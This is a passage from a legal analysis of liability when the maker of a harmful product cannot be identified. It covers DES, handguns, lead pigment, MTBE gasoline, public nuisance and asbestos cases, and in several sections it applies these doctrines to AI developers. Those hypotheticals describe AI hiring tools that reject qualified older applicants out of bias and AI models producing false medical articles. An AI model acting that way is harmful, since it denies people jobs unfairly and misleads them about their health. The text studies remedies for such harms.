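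The judges were wary of imposing a duty that would make gun makers liable to thousands of shooting victims a year for crimes committed several sales later. They wanted evidence that the makers could realistically have prevented these shootings. Federal figures for 1998 showed that 1.2% of dealers accounted for over 57% of the crime guns traced to dealers still in business, but those dealers might simply have sold the most guns or suffered the most thefts. The makers also had no good way to find out, because federal agents asked them about individual guns without telling them what the traces revealed. The court suggested that a maker might have a duty to stop selling to distributors that it knew, or had reason to know, regularly supplied the illegal market, but the plaintiffs had instead attacked broad categories of sales.

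The court separately rejected market share liability because the gun makers had each marketed their products differently, whereas DES makers had all sold an identical drug in much the same way. A gun maker with 2% of sales and disreputable dealers could have put more guns into criminal hands than a maker with 10% that chose its dealers carefully. The plaintiffs had not tried to measure these differences. The court also noted that guns are not identical and that victims can often find out who made the one that shot them. Police had recovered the pistol in one of the seven shootings and identified its maker.

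In a footnote, the New York Court of Appeals pointed out another error that would have mattered even if the plaintiffs had won. Weinstein had estimated that careless marketing raised the risk by 33%, and the appeals judges inferred that guns that had not been carelessly marketed might well account for the rest. Yet the three makers' payments were based on the full $4 million. Scaling them to 33% would have cut the total from about $522,000 to about $172,000. Market shares can be used to divide the harm that a group of wrongdoers caused, but someone still has to estimate how much harm the group caused.

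### Wisconsin opens the door to lead pigment

Steven Thomas was born in 1990 and lived in Milwaukee as a young child, including in two houses built in 1900 and 1905. By July 1993 his blood contained 49 micrograms of lead per deciliter, nearly ten times the level that Wisconsin now defines as lead poisoning. Laboratory tests suggested that the lead came from white lead carbonate, the most common lead pigment in house paint, but nobody could identify who had made it. His landlords' insurers paid him about $324,000 in settlements. He also sued seven companies that had made the pigment or taken over companies that made it.

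The trial judge thought Thomas's case differed too much from the DES cases. Thomas already had a remedy against his landlords. The paint could have been applied at any time in nearly a century, whereas DES was taken during a nine-month pregnancy. Lead poisoning has many possible sources, unlike the rare cancer linked to DES. The pigment came in different forms, and its makers did not control the finished paint or decide whether a landlord let it peel.

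The majority in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005) found none of this decisive and extended risk contribution to white lead carbonate. It reasoned that a settlement with one wrongdoer did not excuse another for a separate wrong. The long period didn't help the companies either, because they were in effect asking the court to excuse their negligence because they had got away with it for too long. The majority left a jury to decide whether lead paint had caused Thomas's disabilities.

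Fungibility was the harder issue because white lead carbonate came in three chemical formulas. The majority considered three meanings of the word (interchangeable in use, physically indistinguishable, and equally risky) and decided that a jury could find the pigment fungible in all three senses. Thomas's toxicologist had testified that the chemical differences had little effect on how much lead a body absorbs. If that is right, the companies' shares of the pigment sold are a fair measure of risk, even though some paints contained more pigment than others. But the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Thomas at that stage, so they did not rule that the pigments were in fact equally dangerous.

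Thomas lost at trial. The jury found that he had not proved that white lead carbonate caused his injuries, so it never had to divide the damages. In 2009 another child, Ruben Godoy, lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. He argued that the pigment's design was defective because it contained lead, but the court rejected this because white lead carbonate cannot be made without lead. Risk contribution meant that these children did not have to name a manufacturer, but the rest of product liability law still applied.

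### Whether the rule was constitutional

Ernest Gibson's suit tested whether a court could lawfully make a company pay on this basis. One defendant, Atlantic Richfield, had taken on through mergers the liabilities of a company that ran a pigment plant in Indiana from 1936 to 1946, but had never made the pigment itself. Gibson's family moved into their Milwaukee house in 1997. The house dated from 1919, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Gibson v. American Cyanamid*.

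Suppose the paint that poisoned Gibson was equally likely to date from any year between 1919 and the federal ban in 1978. The chance that it was applied during the ten years the Indiana plant operated would be about 17%. If the plant had supplied a fifth of the market in those years, the chance that the paint contained its pigment would be about 3%. Yet Atlantic Richfield could clear itself only by proving that the plant's owner never made or sold the pigment while the house stood, or never sold it in that area. Ten years of sales would keep the company in the case, and the jury could then assign it a share of the liability much larger than 3%.

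The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin dismissed the claim against Atlantic Richfield in 2010. It held that liability under risk contribution would violate the company's right to substantive due process. That right limits how far a state may go in taking someone's property, whatever procedure the state uses. In 2014 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed and held that the Wisconsin rule did not violate the federal Constitution. The decision leaves states free to adopt such a rule, though holding Atlantic Richfield liable under it may still seem unfair.

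Wisconsin's legislature had tried to end these suits. In 2011 it restored the ordinary rules of causation for product claims, with a narrow exception for cases like DES. In 2013 it made the change retroactive to cover suits already under way. In the same 2014 decision, the Seventh Circuit held that Gibson had a vested right in his claim, and that due process under Wisconsin's constitution barred the legislature from taking it away. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later split three to three on the same question. Plaintiffs who had sued between the 2005 ruling and the 2011 statute could therefore continue in federal court.

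### The $6 million verdict and what followed

About 170 people had sued in that period. The first three to reach trial, Glenn Burton, Ravon Owens and Cesar Sifuentes, each won $2 million in 2019 against DuPont, Sherwin-Williams and Armstrong Containers. The Seventh Circuit reversed all three awards in 2021 in *Burton v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge St. Eve.

According to the law firm Foley's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint* (2021), the defendants had at times made the pigment and at other times made paint with other companies' pigment. The trial judge mistakenly let the jury hold them liable for either, which greatly lengthened the period they had to answer for, even though Wisconsin's Supreme Court had applied risk contribution only to makers of the pigment. The judge had also allowed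 negligence claims without proof that the product was defective, and strict liability claims without proof that the companies had a duty to warn or that a warning would have made a difference. The appeals court ended the case against one of the companies and ordered a new trial for the other two.

The trial judge then dismissed the remaining plaintiffs' claims, reasoning that the earlier rulings bound them too. In *Cannon v. Armstrong Containers Inc* (2024), the Seventh Circuit upheld most of those dismissals but revived the claims of a few people who had filed their own suits. The court called the litigation "a kind of anachronism" because Wisconsin had recognized such claims only briefly.

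Three of the revived plaintiffs, including Gibson, were still in court in November 2024, after 17 years of litigation. By then, the dispute had moved far from the question of who made the pigment. In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin let them argue that the companies should have warned people about lead paint and bring a new public nuisance claim. The warning claims depend on what the companies had reason to think the public knew in the 1990s and 2000s. The plaintiffs say that people knew about paint chips but not about invisible lead dust.

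### What the courts looked for

The table gives the main reason for each state court ruling after the founding DES cases.

| Product | Case and state | Market share claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | *Zafft* (Missouri, 1984) | Refused | Maker responsible might be absent; little reward for safety |
| DES | *Mulcahy* (Iowa, 1986) | Refused | A matter for the legislature |
| DES | *Smith v. Eli Lilly* (Illinois, 1990) | Refused | No reliable sales figures |
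| DES | *Sutowski* (Ohio, 1998) | Refused | Plaintiff must identify the maker |
| Vaccine | *Shackil* (New Jersey, 1989) | Refused | Threat to supply; federal compensation available |
| Clotting product | *Smith v. Cutter* (Hawaii, 1991) | Accepted | Patients could use any brand |
| Brake pads | *Wheeler* (California, 1992) | Accepted | Similar asbestos content |
| Brakes and similar parts | *Black* (North Dakota, 1999) | Refused | Widely varying asbestos content |
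| Lead pigment | *Skipworth* (Pennsylvania, 1997) | Refused | Period of over a century; pigments differed |
| Lead pigment | *Brenner* (New York, 1999) | Refused | Pigments differed; no distinctive injury |
| Handguns | *Hamilton* (New York, 2001) | Refused | Makers' conduct differed; no duty |
| Lead pigment | *Thomas* (Wisconsin, 2005) | Accepted, as risk contribution | Lead was the common danger; statute reversed this in 2011 |

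Six conditions account for most of these results:

- The products carry about the same risk. Courts usually discuss this under the heading of fungibility, though some have settled for products that buyers could use interchangeably.
- The defendants were at fault in the same way and to a similar degree. This is separate from having similar products, and the gun case would have failed on this point even if every handgun had been identical.
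- The injury is distinctive enough to show that this type of product caused it. The rare cancer linked to DES came close to doing so, while a child's learning difficulties can have many causes.
- The court can define a market and a period, and find sales figures for them.
- The plaintiff is not to blame for the missing evidence. The New York Court of Appeals added that losing evidence is not enough in itself, citing a man who had to name the maker of a missing tire rim like any other plaintiff.
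- The legislature has given some sign that it wants these claims to succeed. New York's had reopened expired DES claims. Congress's vaccine program pointed the other way, because it offered families another route to payment.

No court has treated all six as essential. Hawaii relaxed the requirement of equal risk and Wisconsin relaxed several at once, while Illinois rejected market share liability even though DES met most of them. Equal risk is arguably the most necessary where courts divide damages by sales alone. A distinctive injury matters less if other evidence can show what caused the harm. The legislature's view is relevant to whether judges should be the ones to change the law, but not to whether the shares are accurate.

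### Two replies to the refusals

*Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron 2004) answered the objection about unequal products by proposing that courts adjust each maker's share for the risk of its product instead of refusing the claim. Courts would multiply each maker's sales by the risk per item, then divide the result by the total for all makers. Rostron, a law professor, had worked on a gun control group's brief in *Hamilton*.

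Suppose Ash made 50% of brake pads, with 20% asbestos, Beech made 30%, with 40% asbestos, and Cherry made 20%, with 60% asbestos. If risk rises in proportion to asbestos content, multiplying each market share by that content gives weights of 10, 12 and 12. Ash would pay 29% of the damages, instead of half under ordinary market shares, and Beech and Cherry would pay 35% each. With this method, even the 7% to 75% range of asbestos content in North Dakota need not defeat a claim, as long as someone can show how risk depends on that content.

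This is a good answer where experts can measure the differences. It helps less with the gun makers, who differed more in their sales practices than in how dangerous their products were. A court would need to know how many guns reached the illegal market because of each maker's carelessness. It might start by comparing each maker's share of traced crime guns with its share of sales, but a maker could be overrepresented among crime guns because of theft or because criminals prefer its type of gun. Wisconsin already lets juries consider conduct, but it leaves them to quantify its effect.

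*Write This Down* (Page, 2019) offers a model market share statute for states to enact, in response to the judges who wanted to leave the matter to legislatures. A statute can define the market before anyone sues and specify which sales records companies must keep, whereas a court usually gets involved after the records are gone. It also gives companies notice, which would weaken complaints like Atlantic Richfield's for any product sold after the statute took effect.

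Wisconsin's 2011 statute allows market share liability only under a narrow exception. It covers people who have no other remedy and were injured by a complete product that was chemically and physically identical across makers and sold in generic packaging. They must sue companies that together made at least 80% of the product, and a company is not liable if it stopped making the product more than 25 years before the claim arose. A woman injured by DES might still qualify. Steven Thomas would not, because he had a remedy against his landlords and the pigment came in three formulas.

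## Mixed products and public nuisance: claims where every maker contributed

When a court divides the damages for one DES injury among ten drug makers, most of them probably did not make the drug that caused it. But gasoline from many refineries can mix in the same well water, so they may all have contributed to the pollution.

From the 1980s to the mid-2000s, American refiners added a chemical called MTBE to gasoline to make it burn more cleanly, and a lot of it leaked from underground tanks at gas stations. MTBE spreads quickly through groundwater, breaks down slowly and makes water taste like turpentine. It has no chemical signature identifying its maker.

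### The commingled product theory

*In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether ("MTBE") Products Liability Litigation* (Scheindlin, 2008) concerned a suit over wells in Suffolk County, New York, where the county's water authority had found MTBE in more than 150 of its nearly 500 active wells. Scheindlin, a federal trial judge, explained why a plaintiff who found the leaking tank would still not know whose gasoline had leaked. Most American refineries are on the Gulf Coast, and they pumped their gasoline into a shared pipeline to New York Harbor. A company could take out as much as it had put in, but it received a mixture of everyone's gasoline. Storage tanks in the harbor and on Long Island mixed the fuel again. Trucks supplying rival gas stations then filled up from the same tanks, except for a few premium brands.

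Scheindlin had therefore developed the commingled product theory. The plaintiff must prove that many makers' products were completely blended at the time and place of the harm, and that the blend caused the injury. The court then treats every maker as a cause unless that maker proves its product was not there. One refiner, Giant, could not be liable for spills before it started operating in May 2002, but it could still be liable for a well that opened in 2004. Scheindlin refused to exempt refiners that argued they had supplied too little gasoline to matter, because a small supplier would owe only a small part of the damages.

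The theory can fit individual cases better than market share liability, which relies on errors canceling out over hundreds of cases. A company that supplied 10% of a perfectly blended fuel also supplied about 10% of what leaked into the well, so charging it for 10% of the cleanup is about right in every case.

But real gasoline was not perfectly blended. The suit named almost fifty refiners, and the companies' expert thought no gallon in Suffolk County had ever contained fuel from every refiner active in a given year. Scheindlin agreed that no reasonable jury could find that every defendant had polluted every well, though each had probably polluted some. A small refiner could therefore have to pay for a well that its gasoline never reached.

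### Several liability, with the burden on the refiner

New York City brought a similar suit over wells in Queens, and by 2009 Exxon Mobil was the only defendant that had not settled. Scheindlin ruled that June that a company's liability under the commingled product theory was several, so Exxon would pay only its own share. The city asked for joint and several liability instead, arguing that there were fewer than 20 refiners and that they had caused a single, indivisible harm.

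In July, Scheindlin (2009), in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*, declined to hold Exxon liable for everyone's gasoline. Earlier cases that imposed full liability merely because separate wrongs had combined involved only two or three wrongdoers. Under this theory, the city also had less to prove than under ordinary causation. It had to show only that Exxon's gasoline was in the blend, even if Exxon's part alone would have done no harm. Scheindlin thought it would be harsh to combine that lighter proof with full liability. Sales figures also offered a reasonable way to divide the damages.

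Scheindlin required Exxon, rather than the city, to prove Exxon's share. A California court had put that burden on plaintiffs in market share cases because the defendants might not have harmed them, but in a commingled product case the plaintiff has already shown that the defendant's product was in the mixture. Exxon needed only a reasonable basis for its figure, and it did not have to find the other refiners or pay the shares of those that were bankrupt.

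### What the $104.69 million judgment decided

The trial in the city's case lasted eleven weeks. The jury found that MTBE in the Queens wells, which the city wanted as a backup supply, would peak at 10 parts per billion in 2033. The jury could hold Exxon responsible for leaks at gas stations that Exxon controlled, for supplying gasoline that leaked elsewhere, or, if it rejected both of those theories, for contributing to a commingled product. It accepted the first two and never reached the third. The Second Circuit therefore did not rule on the commingled product theory when it upheld the verdict in *In re: MTBE* (2013).

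Exxon argued that the jury had in effect applied market share liability, because the trial judge had let jurors consider Exxon's share of gasoline sales. The appeals court treated those figures as one piece of circumstantial evidence. One expert had testified that blending put some Exxon gasoline in the tanks of every station in Queens between 1985 and 2003. Another estimated that Exxon supplied about a quarter of the gasoline sold there, and a third expert said that stations leaked routinely. Together, this was evidence that Exxon's own product had reached the wells, and the sales figures helped show how much of it had.

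Because of this distinction, plaintiffs in states that reject market share liability may still be able to use sales figures if other evidence shows that the defendant's product was involved.

New York's causation test also helped the city, because Exxon's conduct only had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. If Exxon had supplied a quarter of the MTBE in the wells, the peak without its share would have been 7.5 parts per billion. That is still above the 3 or 4 parts per billion at which, an expert testified, a quarter of people can detect MTBE. The city would probably have needed a treatment plant anyway, so Exxon might have owed nothing under a strict but-for test.

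The jury put the cost of dealing with the MTBE at $250.5 million. It subtracted $70 million for treating other chemicals in the wells, then assigned 42% of the fault to other oil companies. Exxon owed the remaining 58% of $180.5 million, or $104.69 million. Basing Exxon's share on its quarter of local gasoline sales would have produced about $45 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the jury divided fault rather than sales, compared Exxon only with the companies that had settled, and also held Exxon liable for its own leaking tanks.

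### New Hampshire: one state, thousands of wells

New Hampshire sued over MTBE in 2003, and again only Exxon went to trial. In *The State of New Hampshire v. Exxon Mobil Corporation & a* (Dalianis, 2015), the state's highest court upheld market share liability, a late exception to courts' general refusal to extend it beyond DES. The trial judge had considered the commingled product theory but thought it still required proof about each polluted site, which was unrealistic for a whole state.

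The jury found that the gasoline was fungible, that nobody could trace it from polluted water back to its supplier, and that the state had identified a substantial part of the market. It set total damages at about $816.8 million and Exxon's share of the state's gasoline at 28.94%, so Exxon owed about $236.4 million. Exxon objected that this share covered all gasoline, including fuel sold without MTBE. The trial judge replied that the jury could find that practically all gasoline in the state had become mixed with some MTBE. This made the share usable for dividing damages, though it would still undercharge a supplier whose gasoline contained more MTBE than average.

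The state also used statistics to prove how much harm there was. Its experts used data on 1,584 leak sites and many tested wells to estimate that 5,590 wells, serving 16,276 people, were above the legal limit. Exxon wanted proof for each well. The trial judge thought this would take longer than the lifetime of anyone then alive, and accepted the estimates partly because the state was claiming a single injury to waters it held in trust for the public. About $306 million of the damages was for sampling wells to find out whose water was polluted.

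Exxon Mobil asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review what it called a "trial by formula". The Court had used that phrase in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) in rejecting a plan to try a sample of employees' discrimination claims and apply the results to the rest. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. State of New Hampshire* (2016), the Court declined the case in May 2016. The denial left the judgment in place but did not endorse the method.

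### Public nuisance

Governments can also sue over harms with many sources by claiming public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as the right to use a road or a river. The claim concerns a condition that affects a community, so a government may not have to show which company injured which resident. It can also ask for abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the problem or pay to have it removed.

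The Queens jury also found Exxon liable for public nuisance. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict because New York law makes anyone who takes part in creating a nuisance liable for it, and there was evidence that Exxon knew local stations' tanks leaked. Other federal appeals courts had rejected similar claims against manufacturers under North Dakota and Indiana law. In the North Dakota case, the court reasoned that a company no longer controls a product it has sold, so it cannot remove the danger.

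The same objection defeated Rhode Island's suit over lead paint. In 2006 a jury found Sherwin-Williams and two other companies liable for a public nuisance, although the state had not shown whose pigment was in which house. The state estimated that the cleanup would cost about $2.4 billion. The Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 2008, holding that the companies no longer controlled the pigment when it harmed children, and that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is a private right, which does not become a public one even when it is violated many times.

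California's courts reached nearly the opposite result in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Ten cities and counties sued, and a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. The appeals court upheld their liability because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The governments did not have to show which company's paint was in which house, because the wrong was the promotion. But the court found too little evidence of such promotion after 1950, so it limited the order to houses built before 1951. The trial judge then cut the fund to $409 million, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

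*ConAgra* avoided much of the difficulty that lead pigment plaintiffs faced in *Thomas v. Mallett*, but the court held each company jointly and severally liable for the whole fund. A government suing for public nuisance may therefore not have to trace a product to its maker, and a company can be liable for more than its share of the harm.

In 2019, an Oklahoma trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million toward one year of the state's response to its opioid crisis, although the company had sold only about 3% of the prescription opioids there. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021. It refused to extend public nuisance law to the making, marketing and selling of lawful products, and noted that the company did not control its drugs after selling them.

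Two Ohio counties won about $650 million from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for the pharmacy chains' part in the opioid crisis. In December 2024, the Ohio Supreme Court held that a state product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims arising from the sale of products, even when a government seeks abatement instead of damages. The ruling depends on the wording of Ohio's statute, so it has little bearing on public nuisance claims elsewhere.

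A government suing AI developers might have a better answer to the control objection in some cases. A developer that runs its model as an online service can still refuse requests or withdraw the model, whereas a company that sold paint in 1930 could not remove it from walls. The developer of an open-weight model is closer to the paint company, because it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. *ConAgra*'s test would usually be harder to meet, because the government would have to prove that the developer promoted a harmful use while knowing of the danger, not just that it made a general-purpose model that people misuse.

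If courts decide that AI software is a product, plaintiffs will gain another kind of claim, but in Ohio they might lose public nuisance.

### Boulder's climate suit

A case pending before the U.S. Supreme Court, *Suncor v. Boulder County*, could limit state-law suits over harms that cross borders. The Court heard argument on October 5, 2026. Justice Alito did not participate, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. A decision was expected before summer 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026).

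The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Exxon Mobil and the Canadian company Suncor for allegedly concealing the dangers of fossil fuels and contributing to climate damage. Bond Case Briefs' *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025) lists claims including public and private nuisance, trespass and conspiracy. Colorado's Supreme Court let the suit continue in May 2025 but expressed no opinion on its "ultimate viability", according to the Climate Litigation Database. Two justices dissented because they thought federal law barred the suit.

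In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court is considering whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of interstate and international greenhouse gas emissions. The Court also asked whether it has jurisdiction, since it can normally review only final state judgments and Colorado has not yet tried the case. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* explains that the Court could dismiss the case without answering the main question if it finds that it lacks jurisdiction. A tie among the eight participating justices would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

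At the argument, the justices seemed reluctant to find that the Constitution forbids such suits but also questioned whether the suits could succeed, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*. The ruling could determine the outcome of more than two dozen similar cases (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

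Even a clear win for Boulder would leave open how much of the damage the two companies caused. The case would go back to Colorado, where Boulder would still have to prove causation. Some states have tried to avoid that problem by passing laws that set up climate funds.

### Standing: why Hardwick could not sue

Before a federal court considers who is liable, the plaintiff must have standing, the right to sue. Standing requires a concrete injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy.

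Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter who had used firefighting foam for decades, had traces of five PFAS chemicals in his blood. PFAS are a family of thousands of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and nearly everyone has some in their blood. Hardwick was not ill and did not know who had made the five chemicals. He sued 3M and nine other companies to make them pay for research into what PFAS do to people. The trial judge let him represent nearly everyone in Ohio, more than 11 million people.

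In *Hardwick v. 3M* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the case dismissed. Thousands of companies had made PFAS over the years, and Hardwick had described what the ten defendants did as a group, without facts suggesting that any one of them had made the particular chemicals in his blood. The court required him to connect his injury to each defendant, even though he represented millions of people.

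Some plaintiffs who cannot name a maker may still have standing after this decision. Federal courts heard the lead pigment cases from Wisconsin, although the children in those cases could not name one either. But the children knew which substance had poisoned them, and most of the defendants had made it, whereas Hardwick's suit named a large family of chemicals and ten companies that had made some of them.

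Someone who sued ten AI developers because "AI" spread lies about a medicine would be in a position like Hardwick's. The claim would be stronger if the plaintiff could identify a particular kind of false message and show that each developer's model had produced many messages of that kind, because each developer would then at least be a plausible source.

A government may have an easier time establishing standing. Dalianis explained that New Hampshire could sue on behalf of its residents because the pollution affected a substantial part of the population and the state had its own interest in their health and economic well-being. State courts also apply their own standing rules, which can be looser than federal ones.

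### Harms that only a group can prove

Some injuries from AI may be visible only in statistics. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 600 of 1,000 qualified older applicants, and a fair tool would have rejected 500. Because of the bias, 100 more people lost a chance at a job, but nobody can tell which 100. Running the applications through a fair tool may not identify them, because two tools can be equally fair overall and still reject different people. Each rejected applicant has a one in six chance of being a victim, so each would lose an individual suit.

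The applicants could still have a good case as a group. If 100 of the 600 rejected applicants each lost a chance worth $6,000, the company did $600,000 of damage, and a court could award all 600 of them $1,000 each. As with other forms of proportional liability, the company would pay the right total, but 500 applicants would be paid for a loss they did not suffer. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed awards of this kind for mass injuries, but courts have been reluctant to adopt them.

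In other cases, no single contribution makes a difference, but all of them together do. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on books by 10,000 little-known authors. If the company had left out all of these books, the model might be too poor to sell. But leaving out one author's books would not have reduced its earnings, so no author can show that the company profited from using her work. This is the problem of replaceable sources, with many plaintiffs instead of many defendants.

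New Hampshire's case shows that a court can accept statistics as proof of a total harm. But the trial judge distinguished it from class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, because the plaintiff was a single state claiming a single injury. A class of job applicants would be asking the court to accept statistics as proof of many separate injuries.

Federal standing rules make this harder. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that every member of a class must have standing to recover damages. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a list of terrorists and criminals. Of these, 6,332 lost their claims over the misleading reports because they could not prove that the agency had sent the reports to anyone. The 500 applicants whom a fair tool would also have rejected could argue that facing a biased process was itself an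 injury, but they would struggle to claim damages for a lost job.

A legislature could make the use of a biased tool unlawful in itself and award a fixed sum to everyone the tool assessed, so that nobody would need to work out who had lost a job because of it. In federal court, however, *TransUnion* requires each person to have suffered a concrete harm, whatever the statute provides. A state attorney general who sued on behalf of the public would avoid some of these difficulties, because the state could spend the money on a common remedy without deciding which residents deserved it.

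When there are several possible defendants, group statistics can show that 100 applicants lost out but not whose tool was responsible, and *Hardwick* suggests that adding more plaintiffs will not help. New Hampshire addressed this problem by using statistics to estimate the total damage, then market shares to decide how much of it Exxon owed.

Applying the same method to hiring tools could produce badly wrong results. Suppose five companies' tools assessed the 1,000 applicants, and one company's tool handled 300 of them. Under the market-share method, that company would pay $180,000 of the $600,000. But if its tool was fair and the other four caused all the extra rejections, the company should pay nothing. Exxon's gasoline carried much the same risk as its rivals', but a court could not assume that five hiring tools were similarly risky without testing each one.

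## Liability in proportion to risk in European courts, from asbestos to climate

In England, the leading cases on harm from an unknown source concern workers who inhaled asbestos. Asbestos causes nearly all cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that typically begins 30 years or more after exposure. By then a patient may have worked with asbestos for several employers, some of which no longer exist. These patients often know who exposed them, unlike most women injured by the drug DES, but they cannot show which employer's asbestos caused the cancer.

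### Fairchild, Barker and Parliament

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard three asbestos cancer claims together in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). The Court of Appeal had rejected all three because no worker could prove that a particular employer had probably caused the disease. More dust meant more risk, but one fiber, a few or many might start the cancer, and doctors thought none of these possibilities more likely than the others. They also could not say whether one unknown source or several employers together had caused the cancer.

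The Lords let the claims succeed, holding that an employer that had wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos counted as a cause if it had materially increased the risk of disease. They relied on a 1970s case about a brick kiln worker whose employer provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in dust and developed dermatitis. Nobody could say whether a shower would have prevented it, but the extra risk was enough to make the employer liable. Lord Bingham accepted that it could be unjust to hold an employer liable when it had perhaps done no harm, but he thought it much more unjust to leave the victims without compensation.

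In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided how much each employer owed. A widow had sued over the death of her husband, who had inhaled asbestos while working for the defendant, for a company that later became insolvent, and for himself. By four votes to one, the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann suggested measuring this mainly by the length of exposure, with allowances for its intensity and the type of asbestos. This resembles market share liability, but a worker's exposure history is a better guide to who harmed that worker than national sales would be.

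Suppose a worker has damages of £100,000 and inhaled half of the dust at one employer, 30% at a second and 20% at a third. Only the second is still in business and insured. Under *Barker*, the worker collects £30,000. Trade unions, victims' groups and Labour MPs campaigned against the ruling, according to Thompsons' *Compensation Act*, an account by a law firm that took part. Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma the same year through section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, which makes the second employer liable for the full £100,000, even if nobody else is left to contribute.

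### An 18% increase in risk

Enid Costello worked at a factory in northwest England from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. Her only known exposure to asbestos at work was light, since she worked away from the dusty factory floor. The trial judge estimated that ordinary air gave her a 24 in a million risk of the disease and that the factory raised this to 28.39 in a million, an 18% increase. On those figures, the chance that the factory's dust caused her disease was only about 15%.

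Her daughter sued the company, Greif, which argued that she had to prove its dust had at least doubled the risk. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Greif's appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif* reports. Greif therefore owed full damages for a death it probably did not cause. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips called the consequences of the 2006 Act for such employers "draconian" but said that Parliament had chosen them.

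Phillips also found a puzzle in the earlier cases. If a court can calculate that an employer contributed 30% of the risk, it can also conclude that the employer probably did not cause the disease, so it is unclear why the employer should pay anything. The same difficulty affects any form of proportional liability for an unknown source, because a court can use the figure that sets the defendant's share to clear the defendant under the ordinary test.

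The usual reason for relaxing the ordinary test of causation is that every employer could escape liability under it even though one or more of them certainly caused the disease. This is a good reason in *Fairchild*, where all the likely sources were careless employers, but a much weaker one in Costello's case, where the most likely source was asbestos in the general air.

### Why the exception stayed small

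Bingham confined the *Fairchild* rule to cases that met six conditions, including that all the employers were at fault, that asbestos at work was the only realistic cause, and that the gap in the proof came from the limits of science. *Barker* and *Sienkiewicz* relaxed some of these conditions by allowing claims in which part of the asbestos came from the worker's own business or from ordinary air.

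The courts still required the possible causes to work in the same way. They had already refused to help a premature baby who went blind after a hospital carelessly gave him too much oxygen, because four other conditions, none of them the hospital's fault, could also have caused the blindness. Hoffmann likewise thought the exception should not cover a patient whose lung cancer might have come from either asbestos or smoking.

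Phillips noted that Bingham and Lord Rodger, another judge in *Fairchild*, had not explained why similarity should matter so much. The practical worry is that almost any careless act raises some risk, so a rule without limits would replace ordinary causation. Phillips suspected that fear of inviting too many claims had influenced the baby's case. The Lords later narrowly refused to extend liability for increased risk to medical negligence in general.

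A later judgment of the UK Supreme Court called the area where the special rule applies the "Fairchild enclave". The enclave grew a little in 2016, when the Court of Appeal applied the rule to lung cancer from asbestos. But the 2006 Act covers only mesothelioma, so the employers in that case paid only their own shares. In a parliamentary debate in March, recorded in Hansard's *Asbestos-related Lung Cancer* (2026), an MP asked the government to review this difference between the two diseases.

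False articles by several AI models might satisfy the requirement that the causes be similar, since they mislead readers in much the same way. But a mesothelioma diagnosis is itself strong evidence of asbestos exposure, whereas a man who stops taking his heart medicine may have done so because of a false article, a friend's advice or the side effects. He would first have to prove that the articles persuaded him.

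### Full liability in the Netherlands, shares in the European Principles

In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a woman injured by DES could collect all her damages from any one company that had wrongfully sold the drug in the relevant period. She had to show that DES had injured her and that other companies had wrongfully sold it too, but she did not have to find them all. A company could avoid liability by proving that its pills had not caused her injury.

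The court based this on an article of the Dutch Civil Code about harm that may have come from any of several events. It rejected market share liability because the women would then bear the loss whenever a maker was bankrupt or no longer existed. It allowed an exception where full liability would be unacceptable in the circumstances.

The result is close to the rule for the two careless hunters, except that not every suspect has to be in court. If a woman had damages of $1 million, a company with 10% of the market would owe her the whole sum, compared with $100,000 in California.

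The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code that a group of legal scholars published in 2005, would make the same company pay 10%. Article 3:103 applies when several activities could each have caused the damage alone and nobody knows which did. Each activity then counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage. The Principles are not binding law, though legislatures and courts can draw on them.

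The article's second paragraph covers cases where an activity harmed some members of a group but nobody can tell which ones. Under it, each rejected applicant in the hiring tool example would recover a sixth of their loss. The article fits less well when sources cause harm only in combination, as with the heart patient, whom neither model's false articles would have persuaded alone.

### A Peruvian farmer sues RWE

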